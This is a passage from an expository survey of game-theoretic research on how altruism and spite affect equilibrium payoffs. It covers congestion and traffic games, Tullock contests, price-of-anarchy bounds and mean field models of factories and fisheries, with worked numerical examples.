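| Rock | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Paper | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −1 | 3 | 0 |

For any common weight between −1 and $1/2$, in the only equilibrium both players randomise over all three actions. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.4 increases each player's average payoff from 0.411 to 0.437. If we reverse the sign of every payoff in the table, the same increase in weight lowers each player's average payoff from −0.411 to −0.437.

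In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between the three actions. An indifferent player stays indifferent when every payoff changes sign, so both games have the same equilibrium at each weight. If altruism raises payoffs in one game, it must lower them in the other. As the theorem requires, the equilibrium is stable in the original game and definitely unstable in the reversed one.

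Altruism can lower the average payoff even at an equilibrium that populations evolve towards. In replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, an action spreads if it does better than average, measured here by the blended objective. Under these dynamics, populations leave the equilibrium of the reversed game at which altruism does harm. But in a third version of the game, winning with rock, scissors or paper gives a payoff of 3, 2 or 1, and losing with them gives −2, −2 or −1. A population that starts with any mix of all three actions then ends up at the single equilibrium, where the average payoff falls from 0.069 at a weight of 0 to 0.058 at 0.25 and 0.038 at 0.4.

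This is the most troubling example in the paper, because the population reliably reaches the equilibrium and mild altruism still makes everyone worse off. The theorem doesn't cover it, since the equilibrium is neither stable nor definitely unstable. The losses are small compared with the stakes of a single round. Milchtaich built the game to make the point, so it is little evidence of how common such cases are, but it does show that convergence to an equilibrium doesn't rule out harm.

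The result depends on the kind of evolution. When relatives play a game and natural selection acts on mutant strategies, including mixed ones, a strategy that no mutant can invade must be statically stable. Milchtaich concludes that more closely related animals should usually do at least as well as less closely related ones.

The effect of altruism can change direction as the weight increases. In a game with four actions, Milchtaich finds that the payoff in the fully mixed equilibrium falls until the weight reaches 0.584 and then rises.

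### Large jumps in the weight

The theorem applies to one equilibrium as the weight changes gradually, but a group whose weight jumps might end up at a different equilibrium. For example, two selfish firms earn 0.159 each at the low-output Cournot equilibrium, while two slightly altruistic firms earn 0.038 each at the high-output one. When players choose between a few separate options and don't randomise, the equilibrium can't change gradually.

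For these cases, Milchtaich uses a stricter condition called global stability, under which the overall incentive to switch must be negative for every alternative strategy, not just nearby ones. If two different strategies are globally stable at their respective weights, the one at the higher weight gives the higher payoff. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) proves this for symmetric games with any number of players.

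In a symmetric Cournot duopoly, every symmetric equilibrium is globally stable if the firms' total revenue is a strictly concave function of their total output $Q$, as it is under textbook linear demand. If the price is $1 - Q$ and production is free, each firm earns $(1+a)/(3+a)^2$, which rises steadily from 0.111 when both are selfish ($a = 0$) to 0.125 when both are fully altruistic ($a = 1$). The losses in the opening example therefore depend on its unusual demand curve.

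The condition is also relevant to the exam game, where altruism created an equilibrium in which neither student studies. In a symmetric game with two actions, a globally stable action is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. A student who gives the other a 50% chance of studying prefers to study at any weight up to 1, so "neither studies" is not globally stable.

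### Unequal players and unequal weights

When players have different roles, Milchtaich offers only a partial analysis. The overall incentive to switch now has to combine gains and losses of different players, averaged over the orders in which they could move. The resulting condition is much stricter. In two-player games with finitely many actions, only pure equilibria can pass, and these don't shift gradually as the weight changes. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees a rise in the total, not in each player's payoff. (The 2012 paper prints the theorem for asymmetric games with its directions reversed, and the 2023 paper states it correctly.)

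The stability test can give little protection, as the pump game shows. At a weight of $1/3$, the game's only equilibrium has a lower total than the selfish equilibrium. It isn't globally stable, because the players' overall incentive to go back to keeping the pump and drawing lightly is positive ($1/3$), but Ann and Ben have no better equilibrium to settle on.

The effect of spite also depends on whether one firm or both are spiteful. Milchtaich contrasts the Cournot results with work by Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi on duopolies where the firms' outputs are strategic substitutes. In these markets, a firm that wants to outdo its rival as well as make a profit earns more than a selfish rival, but two spiteful firms earn no more than two selfish firms would.

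### Contests

In a Tullock contest, two contestants compete for a prize worth 1, for example by lobbying a politician. If they invest $x$ and $y$, the first wins with probability $x/(x+y)$, and both pay for their investments, win or lose. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) find in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* that a common increase in altruism always raises the contestants' total payoff, while mutual spite lowers it.

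One contestant's chance of winning is always one minus the other's. Caring about the other's success with weight $a$ therefore has the same effect as valuing one's own success at only $1-a$. (Caring about the other's costs changes nothing, because a contestant can't affect them.) Winning matters less to altruists, so they invest less, but someone still gets the prize. If each unit of investment costs 1, both contestants invest $(1-a)/4$ and have these payoffs:

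| Both contestants' weight | Investment each | Material payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Milchtaich and Zahojay attribute the absence of harm to the form of the total payoff, which is 1 minus the two contestants' costs. Each contestant's cost depends only on their own investment, so the effect of changing it on the total payoff doesn't depend on what the other contestant does. They prove that in any two-player game with this property, an equilibrium is globally stable if each player would do strictly worse by being the only one to deviate. With convex costs, Tullock contests meet this condition at every weight, and the result covers large increases in the weight as well as small ones.

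They also study contestants who don't know which of two politicians will make the decision. Each contestant gets an unreliable signal and invests in both politicians. Altruism again reduces the investments and raises both payoffs. The stability argument extends to other rules for picking the winner, as long as extra investment has diminishing returns.

When contestants have different costs, the guarantee applies only to their total payoff. Suppose contestant 1 pays $x^2$ for an investment of $x$, while contestant 2 pays $y$ for an investment of $y$. If both are selfish, their payoffs are 0.469 and 0.168. With both weights at 0.9, their payoffs are 0.863 and 0.120. The total rises from 0.64 to 0.98, but contestant 2 is worse off. Small investments are much cheaper for contestant 1, who now wins 87% of the time instead of 59%.

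## Traffic and congestion games

In a congestion game, agents choose among resources such as roads, and each resource gets worse for its users as more agents use it. Altruism makes agents leave crowded roads to others, much as it makes them hold back in a contest. This saves time overall when there are very many drivers and all have the same altruism weight, but it can make traffic worse when there are only a few drivers or when only some are altruistic.

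### Two roads

Suppose a very large number of drivers travel between two towns connected by two roads. The first road always takes an hour. The second takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road because it never takes more than an hour, so everyone's trip takes an hour.

As in the public goods example, a single driver has no measurable effect, so altruists consider the rate at which extra traffic adds to other drivers' travel time. On the second road this rate is $x$, because a little more traffic slightly delays all $x$ of the drivers already there. A driver with altruism weight $a$ treats the second road as if it cost $x + ax$, and is indifferent between the roads when this equals 1. If everyone has the same weight, then

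$$x = \frac{1}{1+a}, \qquad \text{average time} = 1 - x + x^2 = \frac{1+a+a^2}{(1+a)^2}$$

As the weight rises from 0 to 1, the average travel time falls from 1 hour to 0.75, the lowest possible. Drivers on the first road still take an hour, so only those on the second save time.

The table compares this with populations in which some drivers are fully altruistic ($a = 1$) and the rest are selfish.

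| Drivers | Share on second road | Altruists' average time | Selfish drivers' time | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| All with weight 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.82 | – | 0.82 |
| 30% fully altruistic | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 60% fully altruistic | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| All fully altruistic | 0.50 | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |

When 30% of drivers are altruists, they all take the first road and gain nothing, while the selfish drivers each save 0.3 hours. Any one altruist could save the same 0.3 hours by moving to the second road. When 60% are altruists, a few of them use the second road, but on average altruists still take almost twice as long as the selfish drivers.

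### Worst and best equilibria with a few agents

When there are only a few agents, each one noticeably affects the others, and a game can have several equilibria. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. For a family of games, each figure is the highest ratio of any game in the family.

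*Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) collects results for linear costs, where each additional user raises a resource's cost by the same amount. The totals count only material costs, and all agents have the same weight.

| Game | Measure | Formula | $a=0$ | $a=1/2$ | $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few agents, any routes | Price of anarchy | $(5+4a)/(2+a)$ | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
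| Few agents, any routes | Upper bound on price of stability | $2/(1+a)$ | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Few agents, each picks one resource from the same list | Price of anarchy (pure equilibria) | $4/(3+a)$ | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Very many drivers, any network | Price of anarchy | $4/(3+2a-a^2)$ | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

In the first row, altruism makes the worst case worse, as a three-agent example from the paper shows. Each agent can take a short route, with one main road and one side road, or a long route, with two main roads and one side road. At $a = 1/2$, the delay on each main road is 1.5 times its number of users, and the delay on each side road equals its number of users.

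If all three agents take their short routes, they share no roads, and each has a cost of 2.5. If all three take their long routes, every main road has two users, and each agent's cost is $3 + 3 + 1 = 7$. An agent that then switches to its short route shares a main road with two others and a side road with one, so its cost is $4.5 + 2 = 6.5$. The switch lowers its own cost by 0.5 but raises the other two agents' combined cost by 1.

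A selfish agent would switch anyway. The others would then follow until all three took their short routes, the only pure equilibrium for selfish agents. Once $a$ exceeds $1/2$, no agent wants to switch alone, so everyone taking the long route becomes a second equilibrium, with 2.8 times the cost of the first. As in the exam game, altruism has added a bad equilibrium to a good one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the first two rows have a common cause. A change of route can affect many people, and altruists care about all of them, so they accept more arrangements as stable. Some of the added equilibria may be worse than any selfish one, and others may be better. This intuition is about worst cases, since altruism can also remove equilibria.

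The effect is stronger when agents split the fixed cost of a shared resource. Suppose ten people share a minibus that costs 20, although one that costs 1 would serve them equally well. Each pays 2. Anyone who moves to the cheaper minibus alone pays 1 and so saves 1, but the nine left behind pay 2 more between them. With weights above $1/2$, nobody leaves, and the group keeps paying 20 times what it needs to. For $n$ agents, the price of anarchy in such games is $n/(1-a)$, which grows without bound as $a$ approaches 1, but the bound on the price of stability falls from about 2.9 for ten selfish agents to 1 for ten full altruists.

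The proof of the price of stability bound for congestion games uses a potential, which is a single number that falls whenever an agent lowers its blended cost (its own cost plus $a$ times the others') by switching. One can first rewrite any linear game so that each resource costs each user exactly its number of users. If $C$ is the total cost and $M$ counts every use of a resource by an agent, the potential is

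$$\Phi = \frac{1+a}{2}\,C + \frac{1-a}{2}\,M$$

Every use costs at least 1, so $M$ is at most $C$, and $\Phi$ lies between $\frac{1+a}{2}C$ and $C$. The arrangement with the lowest potential must be an equilibrium, because no switch can lower the potential further. Its total cost is at most $\frac{2}{1+a}$ times its potential, and its potential is at most that of the cheapest arrangement. Since the cheapest arrangement's potential is at most its total cost, this equilibrium costs at most $\frac{2}{1+a}$ times as much as the cheapest arrangement.

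The bound $2/(1+a)$ isn't tight for selfish agents, whose exact price of stability is $1 + 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.58, as Bilò (2013) notes in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*. It therefore guarantees an improvement over selfishness only when $a$ is above about 0.27.

In the third row of the table, altruism lowers the worst case because the choices are simpler. When everyone picks one resource from the same list and costs are linear, an arrangement whose total cost no single move can lower already has the lowest total possible, so full altruists always reach it. They can get stuck if an extra user adds less to the total cost than the previous one did. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) gives an example in which one resource costs each user 16, 32 or 36 when it has one, two or three users, and another always costs each user 45. Three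 full altruists on the first resource have a total cost of 108. Moving two of them would lower it to 106, but moving only one would raise it to 109, so none of them moves.

The improvement also disappears if agents randomise. With ten agents and ten identical roads, each agent picking a road at random is an equilibrium at any altruism weight. The expected total cost is then 19, compared with 10 if each agent had a road to itself.

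### Games with no pure equilibrium

Selfish agents in a congestion game always have a pure equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik show that a single altruist can remove it. Three selfish agents and one full altruist choose between two identical roads, on which each user pays:

| Users on the road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each user | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Total for the road | 4 | 16 | 27 | 44 |

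If two agents use each road, the total cost is 32. The altruist then moves, because a split of three and one lowers the total to $27 + 4 = 31$. A selfish agent on the busier road can now reduce its own cost from 9 to 8 by moving to the quieter one, which restores the even split. The altruist moves again, and the cycle repeats forever. The game still has an equilibrium in which some agents randomise.

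Any weight above $1/2$ is enough to make the altruist move, because moving raises its own cost by 1 and lowers the others' total cost by 2. If all four agents have the same weight above $1/2$, the cycle stops and the three-and-one split is an equilibrium, because leaving the busy road would save an agent 1 but add 2 to the others' total cost. The mixed group here has no pure equilibrium because its members' different weights make them disagree about which split is worth leaving, not because of altruism itself.

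Hoefer and Skopalik identify several conditions under which a pure equilibrium always exists:

- All agents have the same weight, whatever the cost functions.
- Costs are linear, whatever the mix of weights. Agents who keep making improving switches, one at a time, then reach an equilibrium, though it may take them an exponential number of steps.
- Each agent picks a single resource and costs are convex. In the example they aren't, because the second user adds 4 and the third adds only 1.

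Convex costs don't guarantee a pure equilibrium when agents choose whole routes through a network. Even with quadratic costs, a mix of altruistic and selfish agents may have none, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method for checking.

Agents might also care about some agents more than others. Bilò proves that, with linear costs, a pure equilibrium exists if the agents in each pair give each other the same weight and no agent gives another more weight than it gives itself. If either condition fails, some games with only three agents have no pure equilibrium. By contrast, Chen and colleagues prove that, with a continuum of drivers, an equilibrium exists for any mix of weights.

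### Altruists among selfish agents

Altruists on the two roads helped the selfish drivers and were no worse off than in the all-selfish equilibrium. This result depends on every driver being able to use both roads. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies mixtures of selfish drivers and full altruists who may have access to different roads.

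In an invented example, half the drivers live in the north and half in the south. Both groups can use a bridge, which takes $2x$ hours when a share $x$ of all drivers use it. Northerners can instead take a detour that takes 1.9 hours, and southerners can use a ring road that takes 1 hour. If everyone is selfish, the northerners use the bridge, the southerners use the ring road, and every trip takes an hour.

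If the northerners become full altruists, they count a bridge trip as 2 hours, because it takes an hour and extra traffic delays others at a rate of 1. They start to switch to the detour, and as soon as the bridge gets quicker than the ring road, southerners move onto it. In the only equilibrium, all the northerners take the detour and all the southerners take the bridge, which again takes an hour. The average trip rises from 1 hour to 1.45 hours, because each northerner's trip is 0.9 hours longer and the southerners' trips are no shorter.

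If the southerners were fully altruistic too, they would stay on the ring road, nearly all the northerners would use the bridge, and the average would be just under an hour.

A detour of just under 2 hours would bring the average close to 1.5. This is the worst result Brown finds possible when travel time is linear in traffic and the network is series-parallel, meaning it is built by joining roads end to end or side by side. In this setting, the largest possible percentage increase in total travel time equals the share of whichever group is smaller. If 10% of drivers are altruists, they can raise the total by at most 10%, and the harm peaks when the groups are equal. The harm can be greater when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If it depends on the fourth power of traffic, an even mix can triple the total. By comparison, when all drivers are selfish and travel time is linear,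 the total is never more than $4/3$ times the lowest possible. The worst cases for mixed and all-selfish drivers occur on different networks.

When the roads run in parallel and every driver can use any of them, altruists never increase total travel time. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) gives a similar guarantee for a class of series-parallel networks.

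The worst-case total also depends on how concern for others is distributed. If all drivers have weight $a$, Chen and colleagues show that the total is at most $1/a$ times the lowest possible, on any network and for a broad class of cost functions, however steep. If the same average weight comes from a mix of full altruists and selfish drivers, the ratio can be arbitrarily large on some networks, even if nearly all drivers are altruists. With a few agents and linear costs, Bilò proves that the total can reach $17/3$ (about 5.7) times the lowest possible when agents care fully about some of the others and not at all about the rest, compared with 3 times when everyone cares fully about everyone.

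Hill and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 22, 21, 20 and 1 and a convex welfare function, which shows why the number of altruists matters. Compared with defecting, cooperating with a defector loses a player 19 and gives the defector only 2, while cooperating with a cooperator loses the player 1 and gives the other 20. Altruists therefore have reason to cooperate only if at least 47% of the population already does.

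The 20% loss described earlier occurs at an unstable equilibrium, but the same game has stable equilibria that are nearly as bad. If 60% of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate, each strictly prefers to keep cooperating. Average welfare is then 16.3 (13 for each altruist and 21.2 for each selfish agent), compared with 20 when everyone defects. Cooperation by all the altruists is better than universal defection only if they make up more than 94% of the population.

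When welfare is concave, altruists can't lower it, but they may end up worse off themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $T = 6$, $R = 3$, $P = 2$ and $S = 1$, the average payoff is 2.72 in a population with 30% altruists, compared with 2 if everyone is selfish. The selfish agents get 3.2 and the altruists get 1.6.

### Altruists who spread out too far

In the continuum examples so far, harm came from mixing altruists with selfish agents. *Individual Altruism Cannot Overcome Congestion Effects in a Global Pandemic Game* (Brown, Collins and colleagues, 2021) finds unlimited losses when everyone is fully altruistic. In its model, people choose among infinitely many places to live during an epidemic. Each person in a place with a share $x$ of the population has a chance of infection that rises with $x$ and an isolation cost of $C/x$.

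Selfish people tend to crowd together, and all of them living in one place is always an equilibrium. But the total cost of any stable selfish equilibrium is at most $3/C + R_0$ times the lowest possible, where $R_0$ is the disease's basic reproduction number.

Altruists can end up spread far too thinly. The $x$ people in one place have a combined isolation cost of $x \times C/x = C$, however many of them there are, so a person who moves from one inhabited place to another leaves the total isolation cost unchanged. The total would fall by $C$ if everyone left a place, but no single person can empty a place alone. Altruists therefore consider only infections, which give them a reason to stay spread out.

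If $C$ is 0.1 and people are spread evenly over 1,000 places, isolation alone costs 100 in total. Gathering in one place would cost at most 1.1, even if everyone caught the disease. The number of places in a stable altruistic equilibrium has no upper limit, so neither does the cost.

An even spread over many places is also an equilibrium for selfish people, but it is unstable because a place that gains a few residents becomes more attractive. Altruism makes the even spread stable. The previous section's result about stable equilibria doesn't rule this out, because that result applies to an equilibrium that shifts as the weight rises. Here the arrangement stays the same while its stability changes.

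The model is deliberately simple. People choose once, act separately and can't agree to move together. An altruist cares about the effect of one move, not whether the whole arrangement makes sense.

### Worst cases and individual games

The price of anarchy describes the worst case, so it can rise with altruism even if altruism lowers costs in a typical game. Milchtaich's *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* illustrates this with three agents who each ship one unit of goods and can split it between a short and a long route. Selfish agents send a tenth of their goods the long way, at a total cost of 9.69. As their common weight $a$ rises, they send less that way, and from $a = 1/3$ onwards they send none, which brings the total cost down to 9, the lowest possible.

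Milchtaich proves this pattern for every linear congestion game whose agents can split their loads. In these games, the total cost never rises as the common weight increases from −1 to 1. The same is true between 0 and 1 for a continuum of drivers if costs are polynomials and each road's total cost rises at an increasing rate with traffic. These games have only one equilibrium at each weight below 1, so altruism can't add a bad equilibrium.

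The formula $(5+4a)/(2+a)$ applies to agents who can't split their loads, and the game that attains it changes with the weight $a$. In the three-agent game with main roads at 1.5 per user, the worst ratio is 1 for selfish agents and jumps to 2.8 at $a = 1/2$. This game does not reach 3 at $a = 1$, but a different game with main roads at 2 per user does.

A population with a better worst-case bound can do worse in a particular game. For drivers choosing among the same side-by-side roads, with an average weight of 0.3 and linear costs, Chen and colleagues give a bound of 1.14 if everyone has that weight and 1.21 if 30% are full altruists and the rest are selfish. But on the two roads at the start of this section, the actual ratios are 1.10 and 1.05, so the mixed population does better.

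Agents may also have little reason to stay in the worst equilibria. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves that when a game reaches the worst-case price of anarchy, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in an arrangement that minimizes total cost. The paper also computes bounds showing that equilibria must be more efficient if agents strongly prefer their choices. The theorem is about selfish agents who pay tolls, but it also applies to agents with a common altruism weight $a$, because they act as if each resource charged a toll equal to $a$ times the cost that one user imposes on the others.

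The three-agent game fits this pattern only at $a = 1/2$, where switching saves an agent 0.5 and adds $1/2 \times 1$ to its blended cost, leaving it indifferent. But an equilibrium can be very bad without being fragile in this way. If the same three agents are fully altruistic and all take the long routes, the total cost rises from 21 to 21.5 when one of them switches alone. All three therefore strictly prefer to stay, even though the long routes cost 2.8 times as much as the short ones.

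## Very large populations of partially cooperative agents

In the two-road example, each driver chose once and could not measurably change the traffic alone. Mean field games extend this idea to agents who make repeated decisions over time. These games have infinitely many similar agents, and each responds to the distribution of everyone's current situation (the "mean field") instead of tracking the others individually.

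### Mean field games and mean field control

To find an equilibrium, one guesses how the distribution will develop, works out an agent's best plan given that guess, and checks what distribution results if everyone follows the plan. If the result matches the guess, the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

In mean field control, a planner picks one plan for everyone to minimise the average cost. Changing the plan changes the whole distribution. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (2025) explains that such a social optimum has to beat every other combination of plans, not only those in which one agent deviates.

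Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, work through a simple model that shows the difference. With suitable numbers, we can think of the agents as factories. Each starts with emissions of 1 and adjusts them over one year. At every moment it pays half the square of its emissions plus half the square of the rate at which it changes them. At the end it also pays

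$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x + m)^2$$

where $x$ is its own final emissions and $m$ is the average. Random shocks add the same amount to every factory's cost, and the figures below leave that amount out.

A selfish factory that expects an average of $m$ aims for final emissions of $0.368 - 0.432m$. In equilibrium the average is 0.257 and each factory's cost is 0.613. A planner would lower the average to 0.160 and the cost to 0.588.

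### When every agent mixes the two views

Carmona and colleagues describe two ways of standing between these extremes. In an interpolated mean field game, every agent minimises

$$(1-a) \times \text{cost given what the others do} \;+\; a \times \text{cost if everyone used the same plan}$$

They write $\lambda$ for $a$. Setting $a = 0$ gives the mean field game, and setting $a = 1$ gives the planner's problem.

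Alger and Weibull's "morality" has exactly this form. It leads to the same conditions for a best plan as altruism does, because an agent counts its own marginal cost plus $a$ times its marginal effect on everyone else. So $a$ can serve as the altruism weight here.

Even at $a = 1$, moral and altruistic agents can choose different plans. A fully moral agent always chooses a plan that is best for everyone to use, but full altruists who consider only their own marginal effects can get stuck at a worse one, as they did in the epidemic model. Carmona and colleagues prove that such altruists reach the planner's solution if the conditions for a best plan have only one solution and the costs meet some technical requirements.

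The strongest results assume that agents' costs rise where other agents concentrate, a property called Lasry–Lions monotonicity. Write $C(A,B)$ for the cost to an agent that uses plan $A$ while everyone else uses plan $B$. Monotonicity implies that

$$C(A,A) + C(B,B) \;\geq\; C(A,B) + C(B,A)$$

Under this condition, increasing the weight equally for all agents never raises their material cost. In the factory example, the cost falls from 0.613 at $a = 0$ to 0.592 at $a = 0.5$ and 0.588 at $a = 1$.

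Monotonicity also limits the number of equilibria. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are both equilibrium plans at the same weight. Agents using $A$ don't want to switch to $B$, and agents using $B$ don't want to switch to $A$, so

$$C(A,A) \leq (1-a)\,C(B,A) + a\,C(B,B), \qquad C(B,B) \leq (1-a)\,C(A,B) + a\,C(A,A)$$

Adding these and rearranging gives

$$(1-a)\big[C(A,A)+C(B,B)\big] \leq (1-a)\big[C(A,B)+C(B,A)\big]$$

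If monotonicity is strict, this is impossible for any $a$ below 1, including the selfish case $a = 0$, so there is at most one equilibrium. At $a = 1$ both sides are zero, so the argument fails and the planner may have several equally good solutions. Carmona and colleagues suggest choosing among them by following the equilibrium as $a$ approaches 1.

They also show that there is exactly one equilibrium at every weight, including both ends, if agents want to stay close to one another and the cost is a convex function of the distance between them. Altruism then has the same effect as multiplying this cost by $1+a$, and the equilibrium changes continuously with the weight.

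### When some agents are selfish and the rest follow a rule

In a partial mean field game, a share $p$ of agents pursue their own interests. The rest follow the plan that would be best if everyone followed it, and they never respond to the selfish agents, so $p$ does not measure how altruistic any individual agent is.

The table shows the factories' costs for several values of $p$. The last column gives the cost if every factory instead has an altruism weight of $1-p$.

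| Selfish share $p$ | Selfish factories' cost | Followers' cost | Average cost | Cost if all have weight $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.566 (one factory alone) | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| 0.2 | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.593 | 0.589 |
| 0.4 | 0.588 | 0.605 | 0.598 | 0.591 |
| 0.7 | 0.602 | 0.615 | 0.606 | 0.597 |
| 1 | 0.613 | – | 0.613 | 0.613 |

Costs fall for both followers and selfish factories as the share of followers grows, but selfish factories always do better. Followers do better than they would in an all-selfish population only if they make up more than about 35% of factories.

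One factory that abandons the planner's rule while all the others follow it saves 0.022, which Carmona and colleagues call the price of instability. Until about 40% of factories are selfish, those factories are free riders, with lower costs than they would have if everybody followed the rule. When costs are monotone, such a break-even share always exists, because the selfish agents' cost changes continuously with $p$, starting no higher than the planner's cost and ending no lower.

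The followers' restraint may not last. If a fixed fraction of the remaining followers turns selfish each round, and selfish factories respond only to the latest average, Carmona and colleagues' convergence result implies that these factories end up at the all-selfish equilibrium.

Carmona and colleagues prove that a partial equilibrium exists for every $p$, given smooth costs and either convexity or both random noise and bounded slopes, and that it is unique when $p$ is small enough. The uniqueness proof uses a contraction argument, like the one for best responses with slopes below one. If selfish factories expect the average to be 0.1 higher, each lowers its own final emissions by 0.043. Selfish factories are only a share $p$ of the total, so the average falls by $0.043p$, which is less than 0.009 at $p = 0.2$.

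In other games selfish agents may respond much more strongly than this, but a small enough $p$ always makes the population's overall response weaker than the change that caused it. The equilibrium is therefore unique when the population is highly cooperative, with nearly everyone following the planner. The theorem does not show that it is unique when agents have little altruism. If costs are monotone, though, the partial equilibrium is unique at every $p$.

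### The linear-quadratic model

Dayanıklı and Laurière (2024), in *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?*, study a family of models in which costs are quadratic and each agent's state changes linearly. When every agent mixes the two views, the part of its cost that comes from the population average is

$$\frac{c_\mu}{2}\Big(\lambda \bar X^2 + (1-\lambda)(\bar X^{\alpha})^2\Big)$$

Here $\bar X$ is the population average, which one agent can't affect, and $\bar X^\alpha$ is the agent's own expected state, which it can affect. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent is selfish, because it can't influence this cost and so ignores it. At $\lambda = 0$ it is fully cooperative, because it acts as if the average moved with its own choices.

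The text below the printed formula reverses the two ends of the range of $\lambda$, but the equations Dayanıklı and Laurière derive agree with the formula, and in later work they call $\lambda$ the level of selfishness. The altruism weight is therefore $a = 1-\lambda$ in their notation, whereas it is $\lambda$ itself in Carmona and colleagues' notation.

In a simple case, agents control the rate at which their state changes, the average has no direct effect on individual states, $c_\mu$ is 3 and the other cost constants are 1. The average then follows

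$$\frac{d^2 \bar X}{dt^2} = (1 + 3a)\,\bar X$$

so altruists act as if being away from zero were more costly to them. If the average starts at 1 and the game lasts one unit of time, the results (again without the cost of noise) are:

| Everyone's altruism weight | Final average | Material cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.149 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.013 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.988 |

A weight of one half is enough to achieve 84% of the possible saving.

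Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that this model has exactly one equilibrium under a condition that holds here at every weight and over any finite period. The condition can fail only if a higher average pushes individual states down, and their proof omits a term in that case, so the printed condition may not be enough to guarantee uniqueness. For a population split into selfish and cooperative agents, they prove that an equilibrium exists under a further condition, but not that it is unique. The 2024 paper contains no numerical results on shared resources.

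*Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, 2026) uses a contraction to prove uniqueness in a closely related model. The proof starts with a guess about how strongly concern for the average affects agents' choices, computes the average that results, and uses it to update the guess. The bound on how far apart two guesses can remain after an update is proportional to the altruism weight and grows with the length of the game, so the proof covers only short games and works best when agents are nearly selfish. This limit probably comes from the method, since Dayanıklı and Laurière's proof covers longer games with almost the same costs.

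Cao and colleagues mainly want to help a regulator infer altruism from behaviour. In equilibrium, an agent's action has one part proportional to its own state and another that doesn't depend on that state. The regulator can use the first part to infer how much the agent dislikes exerting effort, and then use the second to infer how altruistic the agent is. The regulator must know the rest of the model to do this.

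### A shared fishery

Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, apply both kinds of mixture to fishing. Let $K$ be the fish stock as a share of its unfished level and $\bar X$ the average fishing effort. With the numbers they use,

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = 0.75\,K(1-K) - K\bar X$$

The first term is the growth of the stock and the second is the catch. A fisher with effort $x$ catches $Kx$ and sells it at the price $2 - K\bar X$, so a bigger total catch lowers the price. Fishers also have costs for their effort and for changing that effort. The stock starts at 0.7, and the simulation runs for four units of time.

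Dayanıklı and Laurière treat a fish stock below 0.3 as a cause for concern, based on World Wildlife Fund guidelines. Selfish fishers push the stock below that level, while fully cooperative ones keep it at around 0.5. If everyone is partially altruistic, a weight of 0.3 is enough to keep the stock above 0.3.

A population split between selfish and cooperative fishers needs much more cooperation. The stock stays above 0.3 when 70% of fishers are cooperative, but not when 50% are. The cooperative fishers know how many others are selfish and adjust to them, unlike the factories that follow a fixed rule. When 30% of fishers are selfish, those fishers increase their effort, and the cooperative ones cut back further to protect the stock.

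Dayanıklı and Laurière report stocks and effort but not earnings. Still, selfish fishers must earn at least as much on average as cooperative ones, because both face the same stock, prices and costs, and a selfish fisher could copy a cooperative fisher's plan. A larger cooperative share leaves more fish for everyone, but the results don't show whether cooperative fishers are better off than they would be if all were selfish.

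Dayanıklı and Laurière conclude that a population does better when everyone is partially altruistic than when some are fully altruistic and the rest selfish, because a split population allows free riding. The factories' costs fit this conclusion, but on the two roads a mix of selfish drivers and full altruists did slightly better than drivers with equal weights.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the split population, because its cooperative fishers minimise only their own group's average cost and ignore the harm they do to selfish fishers. Full altruists would count that harm, so replacing the cooperative fishers with full altruists might well protect the stock better.

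Cooperative fishers also take into account that smaller catches raise the price for others in their group, much as a cartel would, so some of their restraint may have little to do with protecting fish. The model leaves out the cost to the people who buy the fish.

Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that both versions of the fishery have a unique equilibrium over short enough periods. They had to switch algorithms to compute equilibria over four units of time, so other equilibria may exist over that period.

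## Gifts over time and punishment in repeated games

In the fishery, selfish and cooperative fishers choose their plans at the same time. If an altruist instead acts after a selfish agent, the selfish agent can anticipate the altruist's response. This can make the selfish agent behave better or worse.

### The rotten kid theorem

In 1974 the economist Gary Becker proposed, in his rotten kid theorem, that even selfish members of a family will maximise the family's total income if a caring parent later shares out the money. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) explains that the amount each kid ends up with depends only on the total and rises with it.

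Suppose a parent has an income of 10 and a selfish kid has 2. The kid can do a chore that costs it 1 and adds 4 to the parent's income. The parent then decides how much to give the kid. Each one's material payoff is the logarithm of its consumption, so an extra unit matters more to whoever has less. If a parent with altruism weight $a$ makes a gift, it divides the family's income $M$ so that

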